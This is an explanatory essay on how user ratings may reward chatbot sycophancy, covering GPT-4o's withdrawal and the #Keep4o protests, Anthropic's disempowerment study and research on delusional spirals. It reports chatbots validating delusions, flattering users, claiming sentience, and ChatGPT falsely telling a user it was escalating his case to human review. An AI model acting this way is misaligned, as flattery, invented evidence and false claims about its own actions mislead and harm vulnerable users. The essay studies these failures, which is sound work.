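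If GPT-4o became flattering because users in general like agreement, discounting vulnerable users' ratings would have made little difference. Ratings from people who were well would still have trained the model to flatter, and the flattery would have harmed people who were ill the most.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update, HH, cannot have caused all of this harm, because it was live for only a few days and some of the trouble began earlier. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, and the emails to Altman also predate HH. Much of the harm may be unrelated to the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

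### GPT-5 and the demand for GPT-4o's return

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that emerged over long conversations. Many users found the new model cold, and protests began within hours.

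*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for practical purposes such as work, with some overlap. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Another called their chatbot Rui and felt that he would no longer be Rui on any other model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters cared about but not how many users agreed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

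Others objected mainly to having no choice. One post in Lai's study compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and insists they know better what the child wants. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% also made claims about rights, consent or choice, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice only indirectly or not at all. Because the first group is so small, the size of the difference is uncertain.

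Some people said GPT-4o had helped them when they were ill. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. Three days after GPT-5's launch, Altman said GPT-4o would come back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. He admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake.

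The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

In October OpenAI released an update, developed with clinicians, that it said was better at recognizing distress. Altman announced mid-month that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality for it, such as "candid" or "friendly". OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT friendlier. The same month, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

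### The retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer versions offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Even 0.1% could mean 100,000 people or several times that number.

People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty in containing the model's potential for harm. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and said that most involved GPT-4o.

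The protesters described benefits on the same scale. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. He also credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said it had made her more confident and comfortable, and feared its removal could lead to suicides. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. Some compared the criticism of GPT-4o to the panic over violent video games.

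The psychologist Stephanie Johnson saw some merit in these accounts. She thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and she expected some users to grieve for it as they would for a friend (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

Neither the testimonies nor the lawsuits show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed people, because satisfied users have no reason to sue and users who died could not sign petitions.

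### What OpenAI has said about ratings since the rollback

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to start testing for sycophancy before each release. It also committed to blocking a launch if testers had a bad impression of the model, even when A/B tests looked good, so testers could overrule users' ratings at release. OpenAI did not promise in the post to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. In its first explanation, the company had already said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

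OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback". OpenAI was working on measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer at the time. It still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that the product was worth coming back to.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that four months later Altman responded to competition from Google with a memo telling staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on such feedback and could now benefit from the increased use it brought.

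In 2026, OpenAI said that demand for GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and its *Model Release Notes* describe the later GPT-5.3 Instant as reflecting user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. OpenAI did not specify in either statement whether a thumbs-up is still a direct reward, or how much it counts. The protests on social media also influenced how OpenAI built its next models, so ratings aren't the only way users can affect them.

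### Telling a preference for warmth from dependence

Some of the people who wanted GPT-4o back had a considered preference for a warm assistant, and others may have had a dependence that was harming them. The data that companies usually collect do not separate the two, because both kinds of user give thumbs-up ratings, return every day and protest when the model disappears. The demand lasted for months, with Wu collecting 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but a preference and a dependence can both last that long.

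In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship with three OpenAI models and had an AI judge score the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference well within chance. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting crises (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behavior for a loss of empathy.

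That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Scores already close to 9 leave little room for a difference to show. The scoring tool belongs to the researchers' own company. They also tested the versions of the models that OpenAI offers to developers. The latest fixed version of GPT-4o offered there dates from November 2024, so they may not have tested the one people were defending in 2026. Scripted conversations also leave out the months of shared history that many protesters said they valued.

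A more direct test would separate warmth from agreement. A company could offer users two equally warm answers to someone with a false belief, one endorsing the belief and one gently questioning it. If users who love GPT-4o mostly chose the second, the company could give them the warmth they want without training the model to validate false beliefs. If they mostly chose the first, it would be hard to separate their liking for warmth from a liking for agreement. OpenAI's warmth controls are a rough version of this test. Some protesters still found the newer models distant, perhaps because they missed the validation, or because a setting cannot recreate a familiar character.

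Warmth alone might also foster dependence, so a company would need to know how its users' lives were going. It can't learn from a thumbs-up that Estrella was getting on better with his parents. OpenAI has done some research of this kind with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. Following people for longer and asking about their sleep, work and friendships would help distinguish these explanations.

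OpenAI could also ask users to reassess their past conversations. In October 2025 Altman said that GPT-4o had caused some users "harm that they really didn't want". If someone rereads months of conversations and wishes the assistant had challenged them, they have effectively withdrawn their old ratings. The company has good reason to count the ratings of a user who is doing well, knows the case against GPT-4o and still prefers it. But this works only for people who can step back from the conversations, and Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, believes that many are still in their delusions. OpenAI also has incentives to err in both directions. It gains daily users when it treats dependence as a preference, and the opposite mistake may spare it some lawsuits.

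## What Claude users' thumbs-up ratings rewarded

Outsiders can only guess which GPT-4o conversations earned thumbs-ups, but Anthropic has published more about its own assistant, Claude. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported on more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-ups more often than average. Ratings were low when users had acted under Claude's influence and regretted it, but stayed high when users had come to believe something false.

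### Disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone really values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. It takes three forms:

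- Reality distortion potential means that the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion or invents facts.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands questions of right and wrong to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential means that the user leaves personal decisions to the assistant, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as it wrote it.

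Reality distortion potential usually involves an error that the assistant makes or lets pass. For values and actions, heavy delegation is enough to create distortion potential, even if the advice is good. The researchers compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. That relationship has disempowerment potential however good the doctor is. A thumbs-up for a conversation with this potential may therefore be reasonable.

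Claude Haiku 4.5 removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Opus was instructed not to count fiction and role-play as reality distortion. Compared with 350 human labels from 50 conversations, its grades matched 74% of the time and were within one grade 96% of the time. A one-grade error can still affect the analysis of ratings, which separates moderate and severe conversations from the rest.

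### Ordinary conversations and rated ones

The study used two datasets. To measure how common disempowerment potential is, the team randomly sampled 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not users had rated them. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

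About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, which includes suicidal thoughts and other mental health crises, complete isolation, ongoing abuse, and heavy drinking that was ruining the user's life. The more vulnerable the user, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential, and the more often that potential had led to visible harm.

Visible harm was rare. About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. In about 270 (0.018%), the user had acted under Claude's influence and regretted it. The team found no cases of distorted values. The team considers these figures lower bounds because people may regret something later without returning to the chat to say so.

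The second dataset contains 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Clicking thumbs up or thumbs down sends Anthropic the conversation up to that point. People may be more likely to click when they are especially pleased or annoyed, so rates in this dataset cannot be taken as rates among users in general.

The share of rated conversations that showed moderate vulnerability also rose markedly over the year, to about 4% by November 2025. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or better models may have given people fewer coding failures to complain about, which left personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. If so, vulnerable users' influence on a dataset of ratings can grow even when no one decides to collect more ratings from them.

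### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-ups. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential, in all three forms. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it is not just because people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

It is less clear that users preferred these conversations because of the risky answers. Each user rated only the conversation they had, without seeing an alternative. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to an answer that confirmed their suspicions might also have given one to a grounding answer.

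The grading system also skewed the conversations counted as risky toward satisfied users. Opus had to give a lower grade for reality distortion when the user pushed back, and could give a severe grade only if the user rarely or never did. If Claude validated a suspicion and the user objected, the conversation was less likely to count as risky. The conversations that did count came disproportionately from people who had accepted the answers and would tend to give a thumbs-up.

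Timing may also explain a little of the difference. Thumbs-ups rose from 73% of ratings in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Because the comparison pools all the months, risky conversations would have a somewhat higher thumbs-up rate even if users were indifferent to the risk. But even if every risky conversation had come from June 2025 or later, timing alone would raise the expected rate only to about 83%.

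*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) avoided these problems by randomly assigning people to sycophantic or critical answers. Its three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that was either sycophantic or not.

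Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the model again. In the live chats, quality ratings differed by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. Sycophantic chats also left people 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so many apparently did not notice the flattery they were rewarding.

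One of the experiments also bears on the dispute over GPT-4o's warmth. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from their content, making some warm and humanlike and others neutral and machinelike. Tone had no significant effect on perceived quality or on people's intention to return, but agreement affected both. The experiment tested reactions to a single reply about an imaginary dispute, so it cannot show how months of warmth would affect people.

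The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for agreement. Giving a frightened person a grounding answer is also much gentler than telling someone they behaved badly. But the participants came from the general public, so the preference is not confined to vulnerable users.

### Regret and unrecognized harm

Sharma and colleagues also compared ratings among conversations that showed signs of actual harm. The results depended on the kind of harm, but so did the evidence that the classifier required:

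| Kind of harm | What the transcript had to show | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The user had become convinced of something false, or had acted on it, because of the conversation | Above the 79.8% average |
| Distorted value judgment | The user had adopted a value from Claude and later disowned it | Well below average |
| Distorted action | The user had acted because of Claude and regretted it | Well below average |

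These ratings don't reliably show that people are good at spotting bad advice but bad at spotting false information, because the classifier defined distorted actions and false beliefs differently. If someone sent a cruel message that Claude had drafted and remained pleased with it, the classifier did not count a distorted action. For a false belief, regret was one possible sign, but the classifier did not require it. It also accepted statements such as "you've opened my eyes", and a person who writes that is very likely to click thumbs-up.

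So the comparison is mainly between people who had recognized a harm and people who had not. It is weak evidence about beliefs versus actions, but it illustrates that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating measures the user's opinion at the moment of clicking. Harm lowers that opinion only if the user has noticed it and blames the assistant.

Users may not notice the harm even when the consequences are serious. Among the ordinary conversations, the team found people who had ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or moved home because of beliefs that Claude had validated. Some had lost money or faced legal trouble. Most still expressed those beliefs and no regret. People who had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives had a clearer warning, because the other person could reply angrily or block them. Some regretted the message at once, saying "it wasn't me".

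Ratings can favour a harmful answer if too few users notice the harm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an answer harms everyone who receives it, and gets a thumbs-up from 85% of those who haven't noticed the harm and 15% of those who have, while a safer answer gets a thumbs-up from 75% of users. The harmful answer gets the lower rating only if more than one in seven of its recipients notice the harm before they rate it. Enough users might notice in time if the harm came from a badly judged text to an ex-partner, but users who still held a delusion would not notice the harm in an answer that confirmed it, so collecting more ratings would not help.

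A user who gives a thumbs-down out of regret may also be rating the wrong answer. Anthropic's data end at the message the user rated, so if regret appears in the transcript, the user must have expressed it before that message. The rated message may be Claude's apology, and the harmful draft may have come forty messages earlier. If a company trains on ratings of individual messages, it could teach the model to apologize better without making it more careful about what it drafts. To train against the harmful draft, the company would have to trace the regret back to it.

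The evidence on value judgments is particularly thin. Sharma and colleagues had no confirmed example to check their value-judgment classifier against, and it flagged none of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations. They checked the classifiers for beliefs and actions against only a handful of cases. They also report ratings by type of harm, not by the user's state, so the study does not show how people in a psychotic episode or a suicidal crisis rated their conversations.

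Regret is useful evidence that a rating was misleading, but a company that discounted only the ratings people later regretted would still count ratings from users who never discovered the harm. Regret can also be mistaken, as when someone who left an abusive partner feels lonely and wishes they had stayed.

### A preference model and 360 prompts

Ratings affect an assistant only through training, so the team also tested a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering answer, such as a dubious claim or a plea to be told what to do. The team then instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to validate and direct users as much as possible, and kept the 360 conversations in which it most often gave disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus judged which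 were disempowering.

The test used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence. Suppose that half of all answers are disempowering. If the preference model always scored these below the others, sampling would keep one only when all N were disempowering, which happens 25% of the time when N is 2 and about 0.4% when N is 8. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the share would stay at 50% for any N.

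The real preference model behaved much more like the indifferent one. Selecting answers by its scores neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor increased it substantially. If the model had learned from users to score such answers much higher, the share should have risen as N grew.

One possible reason it did not is that Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset users' tastes. The thumbs data may also overstate those tastes, because users rated answers without comparing alternatives and the grading system favored people who accepted what Claude told them.

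Other preference data favor agreement less than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which came from crowdworkers, and by 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers. It led by only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of judgments by annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

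When the user had made an unjustified moral claim, raters leaned toward agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but against it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so this result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who write the prompts reward their own misconceptions. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including the subjects people discussed and the instructions they received. Human feedback does not always favor inappropriate agreement, and a company may be able to reduce this preference by changing whom it asks and how.

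The average from the best-of-N test may also hide strong preferences on particular prompts. In one example from Sharma and colleagues, a person with a report due hasn't eaten by 1 p.m., can't think straight and begs the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to them. The preference model scored the first answer at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. If these scores work like the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap implies that 73% of raters would choose the first.

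Opus had labeled that first answer disempowering, but many people would consider it kinder and more useful than the other. The team also found that Opus's labels were noisy and sometimes depended only on whether an answer added a phrase such as "you know best". A preference model might give similar scores to answers with and without such phrases, yet score answers that confirm a delusion very differently from answers that question it. A single average cannot show such a difference, because the 3,600 candidate conversations ranged from persecution and grandiosity to parenting and daily chores.

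### When the assistant supplies the values

If users reward answers that take over their judgment, training the assistant to steer them toward better choices may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that "substitutes its own value judgments for the user's" also risks disempowering people, even if it is meant to help them. They want assistants to help people work out what they themselves care about. They also acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which is not always harmful.

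This warning applies more to some corrections than to others. An assistant that questions whether the neighbors have really bugged someone's flat is disputing a fact, but one that tells a user to leave her husband, or to stay with him, is making a value judgment. A company that overrode her ratings to train the assistant to give either answer would be making a value judgment too. The researchers make an exception for people in acute crisis, putting immediate safety ahead of empowerment.

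## Delusions, where the rater cannot see the error

A man with the delusion that his neighbors have bugged his flat is wrong about a fact and badly placed to notice. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." The man's delusion is persecutory. Someone with a grandiose delusion may be convinced that they have been chosen to save the world, and someone with an erotomanic delusion is convinced that another person is secretly in love with them. People differ in how firmly they hold a delusion, how far they act on it and how much it distresses them.

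Psychiatrists use the word insight for a patient's awareness that such a belief is a symptom of illness. Insight comes in degrees. With some insight, the man might say he feels watched but remembers feeling this way the last time he was unwell, while with none he is certain the microphones are real.

### An honest rater who prefers the wrong answer

Suppose the man rates answers purely for accuracy, not flattery. He is 95% sure that the microphones exist, so an answer that treats them as real looks almost certainly right to him, and one that suggests another explanation looks almost certainly wrong. A paid annotator who puts the chance of microphones at 1% would also rate for accuracy but prefer the second answer. Asking users to reward truth instead of agreement would not help, because the man already thinks he is doing so. Anthropic's finding that users gave above-average ratings when they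 had adopted a false belief is consistent with this, though it doesn't show how people with delusions rate answers.

A grounding answer may also seem hostile. Someone who believes in a plot can easily conclude that the plotters control an assistant that doubts it. Even without that suspicion, it is unpleasant to report an emergency and be asked about one's sleep.

Some of these thumbs-downs may be deserved. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, which is why therapists try not to argue with patients. If the man marks down "There are no microphones," a developer cannot tell whether he disliked the doubt or the bluntness. He may be a good judge of which of two answers that express equal doubt is more respectful, but he is a poor judge of whether an answer should express doubt at all. His ratings of spreadsheet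 help may be as good as anyone's, since a delusion can leave judgment on other subjects intact. For the same reason, a person with a delusion may still have the capacity to make many decisions.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT a question about math, and the conversation that followed persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. He had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). The episode lasted about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation. Brooks gave the transcript to Hill and Freedman (2025) of The New York Times, who found that he had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

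Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also analyzed the transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he recounts that ChatGPT treated signals from Brooks's future self as evidence that he couldn't die, encouraged him to build a tractor beam, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency. Adler ran 200 of ChatGPT's messages through some of the classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two months before the episode. According to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

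Brooks got out of his delusion with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini. He wrote to ChatGPT that he was "just a fool with dreams and a phone" and that it had failed in its purpose. When he then tried to report its behavior, ChatGPT claimed to be escalating the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. The next one encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic".

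No published record shows whether Brooks rated any of ChatGPT's answers during the episode, but he kept returning and acted on them, which suggests he approved. A company that treats continued chatting as a sign of satisfaction, as Meta did with one of its models, would have counted him as very satisfied for three weeks, even though he later condemned the same answers.

Ratings can record such a reversal poorly, even if the user follows the advice to use the thumbs-down button. Suppose, with invented figures, that Brooks had given 200 thumbs-ups during the episode, then gone back and marked down ten of the worst messages he had not yet rated. The company would have had 210 ratings from him, 95% of them favorable. To reflect his change of mind, it would have had to let his later judgment replace the earlier ratings, including those he never revisited.

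Brooks's later judgment deserves more weight because it rested on better evidence. By then he had consulted a source outside the conversation, and his discoveries had turned out to be imaginary. He was also very upset, which might have affected his judgment of ChatGPT's tone, but not his judgment of whether he had discovered a threat to the internet.

### Transcripts from 19 users

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people whose conversations showed signs of delusion. These people or their families had reported psychological harm. Many participants came through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the researchers knew the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. A language model labeled the messages using 28 codes, and on a sample, its labels agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

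Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. More than 70% of chatbot messages showed some kind of sycophancy, but that figure includes messages that only summarized what the user had said, which a good therapist also does.

Conversations tended to last longer after some of these behaviors. After a message in which the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, the rest of the conversation was on average over 50% longer than after other messages at a similar point. It was more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's claims may have kept people talking, or absorbed users may have drawn out more such claims. Either way, a company that rewarded answers followed by longer conversations would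 have rewarded these.

The study has no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without becoming deluded, so it can't show which behaviors are unique to these conversations.

### Evidence that the influence runs both ways

Mehta and colleagues used 390,447 messages from 19 donated logs to test whether chatbots simply echoed beliefs that would have grown anyway. They found that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of messages and users in 15.3%. That difference alone doesn't show who was leading, because chatbots tend to write much longer messages, which leave more room for an endorsement.

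The team therefore built a statistical model that uses earlier endorsements of delusions to predict whether each message will endorse one. In the model, each endorsement makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. The model estimates the strength of the effect and its half-life, which is the number of turns the affected speaker takes before the effect halves. Strength is measured in log-odds, so adding 0.69 doubles the odds of another endorsement and adding 1.1 triples them.

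| Direction of influence | Strength of one push | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When a user stated a delusion, it strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest cumulative influence was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones, which roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. After calling someone a genius, for example, it tended to keep doing so.

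When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the statistical model, its predictions became much worse (the likelihood-ratio statistic was 2,988 for three parameters, where about 8 is enough for significance at the 5% level). So the chatbots' messages helped predict what users would write next, even after accounting for what the users had already written.

The chatbot's replies may predict a user's later statements of a delusional belief without causing them. If a user was becoming manic and sleeping less each night, the replies might have reflected the change before the user next stated the belief outright, and the statistical model would have attributed the change to the chatbot. An experiment could settle the question, but inducing delusions to run one would be unethical. The sample is also highly selected. People whose chatbots talked them out of a strange idea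 had no reason to join a support group and donate their logs, so the results cannot show how often chatbots reinforce delusions in general. The team also did not model the effect of corrections.

The chatbot's tendency to repeat itself also makes ratings less reliable. After hundreds of validating answers, a grounding answer contradicts both the user and the chatbot's earlier answers. Even a user who had begun to doubt might rate it poorly because it seems erratic or feels like a betrayal. Gemini had no such history with Brooks, which may be one reason it could help him.

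### How a rational user could be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a person must have some weakness in reasoning to be drawn into a false belief. Its simulated user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence.

The user starts out 50% sure of a single fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing the false view with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points toward the truth 60% of the time, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic reply presents whatever evidence best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it. The user assumes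 that the chatbot is impartial.

Because she thinks a piece of evidence is 60% likely if it points the right way and 40% likely if it doesn't, each reply multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Contrary replies cancel one for one, so only the surplus matters:

| Surplus of replies supporting the false belief | Odds that it is true, as she sees them | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
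| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

At 60% confidence, she voices the false belief in 60% of her messages, and a fully sycophantic chatbot confirms it every time, which makes her more likely to voice it again. If she started at 1% confidence instead of 50%, she would need 23 more replies supporting the belief than opposing it to reach 99%, and she would rarely voice it at first.

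Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false belief. Users almost never did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. The rate was measurably higher even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

Banning invented evidence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A chatbot restricted to true statements can still choose which ones to mention. If it has two to choose from, it can find one that supports the false belief 64% of the time, compared with 40% if it picked at random.

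Warning the user also helped only partly. An informed user, who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how much, did far better than the naive one. But when between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic, a chatbot that could invent evidence still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Above 50%, she noticed the sycophancy. A chatbot restricted to true statements misled her even more often, and increasingly so as it became more sycophantic. The researchers suspect that selective facts are harder to detect than inventions. Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him and continued anyway.

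The model includes no ratings, but its naive user would have little reason to give a thumbs-down. She takes each reply as honest evidence, and the sycophantic replies best fit what she already thinks.

The simulation shows that sycophancy could mislead a careful person, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult. Only her reasoning is "ideal", and it starts from a mistaken assumption about her source. Her belief also isn't a delusion in the psychiatric sense, meaning a belief that evidence doesn't shift. Twelve contrary replies would bring her confidence back to 50%. Brooks, who gave up his belief after consulting Gemini, may have been closer to the simulated user than to a patient with a fixed delusion. For some patients, the simulation may describe how a belief took hold without explaining why it persisted.

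### Who could have been identified beforehand

A company cannot identify all its vulnerable users in advance and exclude their ratings if a conversation can itself produce a delusion. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians and later entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis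 or mania.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a systematic search for such patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson and colleagues searched health records from December 2022 onward for words such as "ChatGPT", and three raters read the notes of patients with psychosis. They classified 28 patients as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot.

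This study, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, is the source of news reports from that month saying 61% of AI-related psychosis cases (17 of 28 patients) were first episodes. Among patients who had delusions about AI without documented AI use, the share was 29%, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Even a company that knew every user's history of psychosis would have missed most of the Vanderbilt patients.

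The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 cases, and rarely that it had triggered new ones. A first episode therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot started the illness. Many of these people were probably becoming ill before anyone had diagnosed them. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks they were especially vulnerable because they were looking for an explanation of strange new experiences.

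Psychiatrists disagree about how much chatbots contribute to an illness that would have developed anyway. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the chair of psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical center says that psychosis often follows a trigger, such as a drug or a breakup, in someone with an underlying vulnerability. He worries that a chatbot could be another trigger. Technology has also long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients who believed that a machine was controlling them through invisible wires.

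The frequency is just as uncertain. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news reports, but it never came. The Vanderbilt figure of 28 among 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%, seems to support him. But it is probably an undercount, because a records search finds only patients whose clinicians recorded their chatbot use and misses people who never sought treatment. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this to the model's sycophancy, though many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had more reason to ask about them.

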